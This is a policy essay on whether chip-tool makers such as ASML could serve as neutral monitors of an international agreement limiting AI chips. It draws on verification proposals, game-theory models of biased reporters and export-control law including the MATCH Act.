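# Whether Western chip-tool makers can serve as neutral treaty monitors

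## The machines, their makers and the monitoring proposals

Chip-tool makers build and service the equipment inside fabs, the plants that manufacture computer chips. A few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply most of the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. Training a large AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, so several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit or at least track these chips. Such an agreement would require reliable information about where the chipmaking machines are and whether they are running.

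The vendors already have much of that knowledge. They might pass it to a treaty body, the international organisation that would verify compliance. In that role they would have to be neutral, which roughly means that a rival state could rely on their reports without relying on the governments that regulate the vendors. No such treaty exists, and its institutions have been described only in drafts and research papers.

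### Scanners, and why a limit on chips leads to them

A fab makes chips by building up dozens of patterned layers on a polished silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects a reduced image of the circuit pattern onto the film, one small field at a time. Other tools then develop the film, etch the pattern into the material beneath, deposit new material and measure the result.

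The scanner sets how fine the pattern can be. The usual rule of thumb is

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k_1$ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanner has light of 193 nanometres and holds a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises $NA$ to about 1.35. Its limit is therefore about 36 nanometres. An EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanner has light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an $NA$ of 0.33 it gets down to about 10. Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so the machine works in a vacuum with mirrors in place of lenses, and it makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.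 Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners, and it has never had a licence to ship one to China.

A fab can get below the 36-nanometre limit by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning, but this takes more machine time and causes more defects. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has made chips of the "7-nanometre" generation this way (the number is a trade label and no longer matches any dimension on the chip). Any account of AI chip production in China therefore needs to include immersion DUV machines, because the chips are made with them.

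One reason to monitor the machines, even though the agreement is about chips, is that there are so few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: only ASML makes EUV machines, three firms make the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and judge that tracking components such as EUV machines would likely make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years.

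The other reason is that a production line can turn out chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip is useful. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry that a country could join an agreement, build up a chip industry while complying with it, and then withdraw.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a count of scanners also gives an upper limit on chip output. For illustration, an EUV scanner that exposed 150 wafers an hour without stopping would make about 1.3 million exposures a year. If a design needs 20 EUV layers, those exposures would complete about 66,000 wafers, and at 60 large processors per wafer the limit would be just under four million processors a year. Real output would be well below this, since scanners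 stop for maintenance, some chips fail, and processors also need memory and packaging. But the research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, counts only 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, so an inspector who missed even one or two scanners could miss a large number of chips relative to that total.

A monitor can't tell from the ceiling what a fab made, because a scanner that prints phone processors this week can print AI processors next week. The monitor would also want to know how the machine has been working. The fab has this information, as does the vendor to a lesser extent.

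### The vendors and what they ordinarily know

| Vendor | Base | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands | EUV scanners, immersion and older DUV scanners |
| Nikon | Tokyo, Japan | Immersion and older DUV scanners |
| Canon | Tokyo, Japan | Older lithography machines, without immersion |
| Tokyo Electron | Tokyo, Japan | Coating and developing, deposition, etching |
| Applied Materials | Santa Clara, California | Deposition, etching, ion implantation |
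| Lam Research | Fremont, California | Etching, deposition |
| KLA | Milpitas, California | Inspection and measurement |

Chinese firms make competing tools in several of these categories, including older lithography machines, and the vendors in the table would have no records of the Chinese tools.

In ordinary business a vendor comes to know a fair amount about each machine:

- the delivery address, and usually the buyer's stated purpose, which an export licence may require;
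- the installation, since its own engineers reassemble and calibrate the machine on site;
- what its engineers see on later service visits;
- the customer's orders for spare parts, some of which wear out with use;
- remote data on the machine's condition and activity, where the customer allows the connection.

Vendors' records show where machines are more reliably than how they are used. In 2026, ASML gave an account of where its EUV machines are. The records become less reliable when customers rely less on the vendor. A customer can resell an older scanner, service it with its own staff, buy parts elsewhere or refuse the remote connection. The vendor also does not normally learn which chip design a machine was printing, which may be what a treaty body wants to know. There is some redundancy, because a Tokyo Electron coating machine is often joined to another company's scanner, so two vendors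 may know of the same installation.

### Who would collect the information

Baker (2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for the machines themselves in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He imagines an agreement under which states would have to notify an international organisation of their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, giving locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers. He offers the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, and says it is not a policy suggestion.

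Baker then describes three ways a state could cheat. It could declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce. To detect this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power systems, monitoring the fab's purchases of materials, and continuously checking whatever leaves the site. A state could also hide extra machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms. Finally, a state could build a fab and not declare it. Satellites might detect the construction, and challenge inspections (visits at short notice to a suspect site) could settle suspicions, but Baker also wants someone to monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs.

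This last measure treats the vendors as sites to be monitored. For especially centralised suppliers, Baker adds possible video surveillance and perimeter monitoring, and no supplier fits that description better than ASML. This is close to the reverse of making the vendor a monitor. The vendor's sales ledger would count as evidence because someone else had checked it against what left the factory.

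The history of nuclear inspections suggests the ledger would be worth having. By Baker's account, inspection systems designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and in three of the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated such sites, it learned of them mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. If a hidden fab got its scanners from a Western vendor, a complete sales record would show machines that no declared fab could account for, even without a tip from an intelligence agency. The record would show much less if the fab got them from a Chinese maker, or second-hand through a chain of resellers.

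Baker doesn't say who would install the instruments. In estimating inspection costs, he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. This seems to favour having the vendor install the instruments, since its engineers understand the inside of a scanner and already have reasons to open it, though Baker doesn't draw that inference.

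Wasil and colleagues propose that national or international inspectors visit fabs and record the lithography machines there. Inspectors who found an EUV machine would know what kind of chip the site can make. Wasil and colleagues foresee that a state might evade inspection by concealing manufacturing capability. Outside the fab, they suggest that governments could track equipment through customs records, and they cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks what buyers do with exported American defence technology. Blue Lantern works as a model of tracking, but it is an awkward precedent for a body that has to look impartial, because it enforces one country's export law.

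The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most specific of the proposals about who would hold authority. It would create a Coalition Technical Body with a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body, and each member could veto its decisions. Under Article VI, the technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip production and its key inputs, and production would halt at any fab where tracking proved infeasible. Nobody could sell or transfer AI chipmaking equipment without the body's authorisation, and even a transfer within a member state would need the council's consensus. Under these terms, the United States and China could each block ASML shipments to the other's fabs, while the Netherlands and Japan would initially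 have no seat on the council.

The technical body itself would track every sale and transfer of scanners that count as AI chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods for production to an annex they have not written, so the draft does not say what records or inspections the body would use. Their rules for AI training are much more specific, requiring written approval for medium-sized training runs from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Vendor records would be an obvious first source for tracking the scanners, but this is a guess about the missing annex.

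The definitions also make some machines hard to classify. Article II counts as AI chipmaking equipment anything "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", which includes etching, deposition and measuring tools as well as scanners, and so potentially covers every vendor in the table. Equipment for other advanced chips, from the 28-nanometre generation onwards, could move freely between member states under the same article that controls AI equipment. An immersion DUV scanner can belong in either category, depending on how its owner uses it. A treaty body could classify the scanner at sale by the buyer's stated purpose, but it would need continuing information about use to know whether the classification still held. The commentary on Article VI names EUV machines as an input to monitor but does not mention immersion DUV.

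### Where the proposals rely on companies

Some of the monitoring proposals rely on company cooperation, mostly from companies other than the toolmakers. One group of methods in Wasil and colleagues requires agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers, because it depends on chips that report their own location or detect forbidden uses. The manufacturers would contribute engineering, and everyone would have to trust the chips rather than the manufacturers' word about a customer.

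Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, comes nearest to proposing a supplier as a monitor. His 28 candidate mechanisms include collaboration with the three main makers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to ensure that nobody uses their tools in breach of an agreement. He proposes similar collaboration with chip manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, which see much of their customers' designs in the course of business. The same reasoning applies to a company that services scanners, which already has access to the machines and could report what it sees to the verification authorities. Scher mentions that outside analysts can check on the manufacturers independently by taking a finished chip apart and inferring its performance. He describes no equivalent check for the software firms. For a scanner, the equivalent would be an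 inspector examining the machine in person.

Scher's verification authorities might be a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory states, though he leaves the design open as a political question. He argues that warrants would probably have to be international, to prevent both lax self-policing by states and overreach by foreigners. He also argues that signed statements of compliance from a firm's own employees would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. He does not apply the same suspicion to the software and manufacturing companies he would recruit to help.

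Scher and Thiergart have the harshest threat model of the group. They assume that states may spend billions of dollars on subverting verification, and they want mechanisms that do not depend on the monitored party telling the truth. They also take seriously the fear that a rival has planted a backdoor in a chip's security hardware. For the chip supply chain, they recommend registering key production facilities, inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs, and placing multilateral export controls on production equipment. The export controls would reduce the number of countries whose participation matters. But a vendor would then be helping to carry out those controls while treaty monitors also needed its records, and Beijing might find the two roles hard to tell apart.

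Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including those of Scher and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. Three of the eight include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten's table has no separate category for a register of chipmaking machines, but they conclude that tracking the equipment as well as the chips would strengthen control once smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous and covert fabs become easier to build. They set aside legal and commercial frictions, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and who would run the system.

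None of these authors, when discussing chip production, asks whether the other side would believe the company. Baker comes close when he lists limiting partiality among the pressures on negotiators of past nuclear verification systems, but he does not apply the point to suppliers. In most of the schemes the omission matters little, because inspectors or instruments would produce the evidence and a vendor's word would only supplement it. It matters much more for Scher's collaborations, and for any treaty body that used ASML's service records to fill the empty annex to Article VI.

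## What a neutral monitor must be

To count as neutral, a vendor or anyone else who monitored a treaty would have to pass four tests.

1. The monitor has no stake in the finding. It neither gains nor loses money, contracts or standing by reporting a violation, or by reporting none.
2. It takes no orders from a party. No government bound by the agreement can tell it where to look, what to report or what to leave out.
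3. It gives all parties equal access to what it finds, in the same detail and at the same time.
4. It permits no secondary use. Nobody can take monitoring data (records of a scanner's location, condition and use) and apply it to export controls, military planning or intelligence.

The tests concern the monitor's position, so a company with scrupulous staff could still fail all of them. A monitor can also pass some and fail others. For example, a vendor that sells nothing in the host state might have little commercial stake in a finding there but still answer to a government that cares a great deal about it.

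A neutral monitor must have no stake in the treaty's survival, because an official whose job depends on the agreement has a reason not to find a violation that would end it. The parties also need equal access to the monitor's findings, but not necessarily to the underlying data. A treaty could limit every party to a yes or no on whether a fab complied, which would leave less information to misuse. But a chip-tool vendor already has the underlying data, so the treaty would also have to restrict what the vendor's home government could obtain from it.

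### Competence, honesty and credibility

Neutrality, competence, honesty and credibility are separate qualities, and a monitor can have one without the others. An inspector from a country outside the agreement who skips the fab visits and files the same worthless form for everybody is neutral, because he has no stake and no orders, but he is not honest. An intelligence officer working under cover as a service engineer might be competent enough to tell quickly how hard a scanner had been running, while serving one government and lying about why he was there. A vendor's engineer who had been shown an altered log might report honestly but wrongly that a scanner had stood idle, and a rival who knew his employer might not believe him anyway.

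Cases of credibility alone are harder to find. One that comes close is the American intelligence agencies' conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the agencies reached it almost entirely by presumption, but senior officials in Washington believed it. The analysts may well have been sincere, but they worked for one side of the dispute and had little direct evidence.

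An honest, well-informed reporter can also fail to persuade. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, a working paper on mediation, recounts how US secretary of state Alexander Haig tried to avert the Falklands War in 1982 by telling Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight to retake the islands. Haig was right, but by his own account he sympathized with Britain, and the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, answered Haig's envoy, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

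### Three ways to fail

A monitor makes a false accusation when it reports a violation that has not happened, exposing the accused state to undeserved penalties. Sincere observers can make this mistake. Coe and Vaynman recount that before the 2003 war, high-level American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. A vendor might make a false accusation under pressure from its home government, or because its engineers mistake a customer's secrecy for evidence of a violation.

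A concealed violation harms the other parties, who go on complying while one state does not. A vendor could conceal a violation to keep a customer, and governments can have a motive too. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process (NIPP, 2026). This is a critic's generalisation, but if it is even partly right, a state harmed by a violation may help to conceal it.

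The third failure is a leak, which can happen even when every report is accurate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission, UNSCOM, to oversee Iraq's disarmament. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A leak from a fab would probably be less dramatic. For example, an export-control office might use the same service log that helps a treaty body estimate output to work out which spare part the fab most needs.

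### What bias does to an alarm

A hypothetical example illustrates how much false accusation and concealment matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites hide an undeclared scanner, and a good monitor flags 80% of violations and 2% of compliant sites. It would raise 80 true alarms and 18 false ones, so an alarm would increase the chance that a site hides a scanner from 10% to about 82% (80/98).

Now suppose that pressure makes the monitor flag 30% of compliant sites. It still catches 80 violators, but it also flags 270 compliant sites, so an alarm raises the chance that a site is in violation to only 80/350, or about 23%.

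When a monitor protects its customers, the absence of a flag is weak evidence of compliance. If it flags only 20% of violations and 2% of compliant cases, it leaves 962 of the 1,000 sites unflagged, and 80 of those hide a scanner. An unflagged site therefore still has about an 8% chance of hiding one, only slightly below the initial 10%. With the good monitor, that chance falls to about 2%.

| Illustrative monitor | Violations flagged | Compliant cases flagged | Chance of a hidden scanner after an alarm | After silence |
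|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 2% | 82% | 2% |
| Pressed to accuse | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| Concealing | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |

An incompetent monitor could have the same error rates as a biased one, but its errors are easier to correct by adding a second team. If that team had the same 30% false-alarm rate but erred for unrelated reasons, alarms from both would raise the chance of a violation to about 44%. If both teams answered to the same government, the second alarm might add almost no evidence.

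A government that suspects the monitor of bias will discount its alarms much as it would if the monitor were biased. If it thought the monitor equally likely to be good or pressed to accuse, it would expect false alarms in 16% of compliant cases and put the chance of a violation after an alarm at about 36%, even if nobody had pressed the monitor. A government sure that the monitor was good would put that chance at 82%. This is a reason to test for stakes and orders, which outsiders can partly examine, rather than for good faith.

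### What an interested reporter can convey

The example takes the error rates as fixed. In practice, an interested monitor chooses what to report, and its readers know that. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a quantity that the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when they take no effort or money to send and nobody can check them.

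In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the scale into ranges and reports only which range the quantity falls in. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

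To see what this could mean for a vendor, let 0 stand for a fab whose scanners are idle and 1 for a fab running them flat out, with every value in between equally likely. The treaty body wants the most accurate estimate it can get. The vendor knows the true value and, to protect its customer, would like the estimate to come out lower by an amount $b$. If each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the estimate it wants, the largest possible number of ranges $N$ is the largest whole number for which

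$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

With $b = 0.02$, the vendor can convey five ranges. With $b = 0.1$, it can convey only two, above 0.7 and below 0.7. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, a single range covers the whole scale, so the message conveys nothing. The ranges are also unequal. "Above 0.7" covers much less of the scale than "below 0.7", so the treaty body learns more when the vendor admits heavy use than when it offers reassurance.

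The cheap-talk model suits the parts of a vendor's knowledge that nobody else can check, such as an engineer's impression of how hard a machine had been working, or the sales staff's view of why a customer ordered extra parts. It fits delivery records and serial numbers poorly, because an inspector can check them against the machine itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A treaty body could treat a missing record of this kind as suspicious if it knew that the record should exist and that the vendor was free to share it. If the vendor's home law forbade sharing the record, its absence would have an innocent explanation, and the treaty body could infer very little from it.

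The model also assumes that the receiver knows which way the sender leans and by how much. A vendor may want both to keep a customer and to please the government that issues its export licences. A reader who can't tell which motive was stronger won't know which way to correct the vendor's report. Publishing the vendor's interests would help, though perhaps not enough. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most subjects showed a limited aversion to lying, and the results suggest that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't ensure unbiased advice.

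### Why a partial monitor may be believed

Kydd's model, published as Kydd (2003), gives a reason to doubt that people will believe a monitor more if it is less biased. The working paper gives the details.

A state is deciding how much to demand of an opponent without knowing whether the opponent would rather fight than concede. A mediator has imperfect information about this. If she says the opponent is weak, the state demands more and the risk of war goes up. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore say the opponent is strong, whatever she thinks. Because the state can work this out, it ignores her.

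With Kydd's illustrative numbers, a mediator's temptation to lie is considerable. If she thinks the opponent is probably weak, and the state believes her when she says so, the chance of war is 20%. She could cut it to about 3% by claiming the opposite. She prefers to tell the truth in every case only if she values the state's gains at roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times what the state itself does. Above that range, she would urge the state on even when she thought the opponent would fight.

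Kydd's real-world example of a mediator who was believed comes from the Kosovo war of 1999. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept a deal only slightly better than one he had already refused. Russia leaned towards Serbia, which is why, in Kydd's account, Milošević could believe the Russian warning that NATO might invade.

For a treaty monitor, "your rival is complying" corresponds to "your opponent will fight", because both counsel restraint. An inspectorate that wanted above all to keep the treaty alive would have reason to report compliance whether or not there was a hidden scanner. By Kydd's reasoning, reassurance is worth having when it comes from someone who would have been glad to report a violation. If a vendor favoured Washington, Washington might believe it when it cleared a Chinese fab. Beijing would have much less reason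 to believe the same vendor about a fab in Arizona, and would probably want its own witness there. Whether the vendor would favour Washington is also in doubt, since a company that earns money from Chinese fabs has a commercial reason to clear them.

None of this is an argument against the test of having no stake. Kydd's "unbiased" mediator has no preference about who gets what, but she does have a stake, because she strongly prefers peace. Someone indifferent to the whole outcome can be truthful, like the person in Kydd's example who is asked the time by a stranger and has no reason to mislead her. But it is hard to think of an organisation that would take the trouble to inspect fabs without caring what became of the treaty.

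A vendor is better placed than Kydd's mediator in several respects. The mediator reports on a state's willingness to fight, which may never be tested, so Kydd doubts that concern for reputation would always keep mediators honest. A treaty body can check a vendor's statement about a scanner's location by visiting the site. Kydd also says that good mediators are rare, because those who share one side's preferences seldom have new information about the other. A vendor with American ties and engineers inside Chinese fabs could be an exception.

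Kydd's later model, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), is less encouraging for a partisan monitor. It may also be the closer match, since certifying compliance largely means vouching that a party can be trusted. In this model, a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective, and so is one interested only in promoting cooperation. In a single round with no built-in commitment to honesty, the mediators who succeed care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and are not too averse to conflict. A reputation for honesty can offset a limited bias. Beijing might well not regard a company subject to American export rules as moderate.

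The vendors' home countries could count in their favour. Building on Kydd's work, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception is riskier for mediators from democracies, because the media there are more likely to uncover it. This should deter a Dutch or Japanese company from inventing a violation. It would do less to prevent a leak, because a company that lawfully handed its records to its own government would not have deceived anyone.

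Kydd also explains why a state might admit a monitor biased against it. If everyone takes refusal as a sign that a state has something to hide, refusing hurts the state more than accepting. In his model this norm is often useful, because it lets mediation go ahead. But a state may have things to hide besides violations.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors at sites such as Iraq's presidential palaces to protect his regime, and that Washington largely failed to see this. The palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but Saddam also lived in them while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety.

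They generalise the case into a model with a monitoring side and a monitored state that could secretly arm. In each period, arming costs the monitored state $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it has not succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability $\tau$, which is higher when the state opens itself to monitoring. The state will not cheat covertly if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

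The left side is what the state stands to lose by cheating, which is the surplus $S$ weighted by the chance that the cheating is detected. The deal creates this surplus by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where $W$ is what the state could expect from a conflict once armed, $V$ is what it would get if caught and punished, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The inequality sets a minimum for $\tau$, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

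A second condition, the security requirement, sets a maximum level of openness. The more the monitoring side learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of openness will work. In the model, if openness did no harm to the monitored state, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

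In some of their historical cases, the harm lay in exposing weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces, partly because it did not want others to learn how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Limits on large warships needed no inspectors, since nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. The United States first proposed that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allow visits to any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The negotiators eventually got past the problem by agreeing on more limited inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others.

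Much of this applies to fabs. A scanner's service history could reveal idle machines, poor output or a shortage of parts, much as an inspection would have revealed Britain's stocks. Coe and Vaynman count sanctions among the harmful actions the monitoring side might take, so a government that used treaty data to tighten export controls would do the kind of harm they model. They expect the conflict between transparency and security to be milder at civilian-run sites with few other secrets. Many fabs might fit that description, but a fab that also made chips for weapons would not.

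Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor would in principle remove the conflict, because it would get the access it needed and reveal only whether the state was complying. In practice, they warn, a state may fear that the monitor is partial and will not disclose evidence of cheating, or that an adversary will infiltrate it, as reportedly happened with UNSCOM. States would have both fears about a chip-tool vendor acting as the monitor.

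The formal model differs from monitoring by a vendor in other ways. Its monitor is the rival state, which has no customers to protect. A state in the model moves from closed to open when it accepts monitoring, whereas a fab that relies on a Western vendor for service is partly open before any treaty. The treaty might add little to the fab's exposure, or it might add a lot if it turned scattered service notes into a continuous record. A state in the model can also shut the monitors out and then arm. A fab that shut out its vendor would lose maintenance and parts as well, which would slow it down unless its own staff or a domestic supplier could take over.

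The model assumes that a compliant state never triggers an alarm, so it leaves out false accusations. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state might comply and still be punished. At a rate like the 30% in the example above, even a host state with no secrets to protect would have good reason to refuse the monitor.

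## Dutch, Japanese and American power over the vendors

All monitors, including a treaty body's inspectors, are subject to some country's law, so being bound by a party's law doesn't by itself stop a vendor from being neutral. A rival needs to know whether that law lets the party interfere with the monitoring. A government could forbid the vendor to service a machine, compel it to hand over what it knows, or order it to keep the disclosure secret.

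A ban on service cuts off the evidence and lets one party decide which fabs the monitor sees. Compelled disclosure lets a government use the monitoring data for other purposes. Secrecy orders make both harder to police, because outsiders cannot tell a vendor that has received no order from one that is forbidden to mention it. Governments have used some of these powers on toolmakers, while others are allowed by statute but have no public record of use.

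### Forbidding service

The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports under the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), which lets member states add their own items on public security grounds. The Dutch government added the more capable immersion DUV scanners in 2023 and, in September 2024, two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which had until then needed an American licence. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion column, treats this shift from American to Dutch licensing as evidence that Washington gets results by negotiating.

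The Dutch rule also covers software for the listed machines and the technical information needed to use them. Visits by engineers are harder to license than shipments of parts, but engineers can do little without parts and software. A government that withheld both could end most servicing without formally banning it. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that The Hague would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of that year. If it did, the effect was limited. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, both the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to service equipment in Chinese fabs, including machines that they might no longer be allowed to sell there.

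American pressure sometimes shapes Dutch export decisions. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China at the last minute in 2019. According to Amuse on X, the scanner contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale directly, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch were shown an American intelligence assessment.

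Japan's main instrument is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which requires companies to get a licence to export listed goods. A separate article requires a licence to provide listed technology to foreigners, which could include advice on repairing a machine. In July 2023 the economy ministry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list. It set easier rules for exports to about 40 friendly destinations, which did not include China.

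American law reaches furthest because the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations can apply to goods anywhere in the world. A foreign-made machine can be covered if its American content exceeds a threshold, which is usually 25% but zero for some scanners. It can also be covered under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies to certain foreign goods made with American technology or in plants that depend on it. In December 2024 the department wrote a version of the rule for chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment exported from certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. A scanner shipped from Veldhoven is therefore largely outside that version, although the department could remove the exemption.

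The regulations also govern people. Since October 2022, "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States) have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even with tools that the regulations don't otherwise cover. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop supporting Chinese customers. A year later Commerce exempted individuals working for companies based in allied countries, but American companies remained bound. According to ChinaTalk, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may. Three of the largest vendors have therefore already lost their ordinary access to the Chinese fabs where monitoring would matter most under a treaty.

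### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would put the Dutch and Japanese companies in much the same position. Members of both parties introduced the bill, known as the MATCH Act, in April 2026. The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and fabs it covers, while they pressed allies to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, the officials would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted them, or name those that had not. The United States would then extend its own controls to equipment from the named countries, and would require a licence for all servicing at the listed Chinese fabs, with a policy of refusing it.

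On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. The replacement text offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is gentler on allies, giving them more time and dropping the express policy of refusing service licences. One clause makes the change on licences less clear, because it would require officials to certify each year that service licences face "the same standard", which may refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause.

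*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version of the bill that keeps the shorter deadline. Commerce would have to act only if diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security.

| Version | Time for allies | Possible extension | Servicing at listed Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, as introduced | 150 days | Up to 90 days | Licence needed, policy of denial |
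| House committee substitute, as offered | 240 days | Up to 60 days | Licence needed, no express policy of denial |
| Senate | 150 days | Up to 90 days | Licence needed, policy of denial |

Both House texts cover foreign products with any controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumed to be designed or made with American technology. Modern scanners probably all contain such a chip. The committee's text also invites Commerce to act indirectly, by restricting what foreign companies may do with essential American components. ASML makes the light sources for its scanners in San Diego, so these restrictions alone would probably be enough to control its scanners.

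The Dutch government has openly fought the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported on 18 November that the government considered the act's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. A week later, during a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that the Dutch were focused on making sure the act did not pass, as Zhang notes. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma then raised the matter at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 30 November. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reported that he left with the support of the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who said that controls between allies must be agreed and not imposed. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that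 Brussels was already preparing for a trade confrontation if the bill passed.

This counts against the simplest form of the Chinese suspicion, that the Dutch government does whatever Washington wants. But the Dutch objection is mostly about who decides. The Dutch government has not offered to give up its own licensing of ASML, and a Chinese official who remembered that it yielded to Washington in 2019 might expect it to do so again.

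The bill's sponsors meanwhile tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner offered it as an amendment to the House version in June. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press item reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that by mid-July senators planned to include it in a package of changes to their version. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker who had to agree, had approved attaching it to the final version. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed little.

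As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten still planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The bill looked likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### What ASML could still see

The definition of servicing matters more for monitoring than the deadline. In both House texts it covers work "whether in-person or remote" and includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosing, software updates and troubleshooting. After delivering a machine, a vendor learns about it almost only through this work. Neither text exempts treaty verification.

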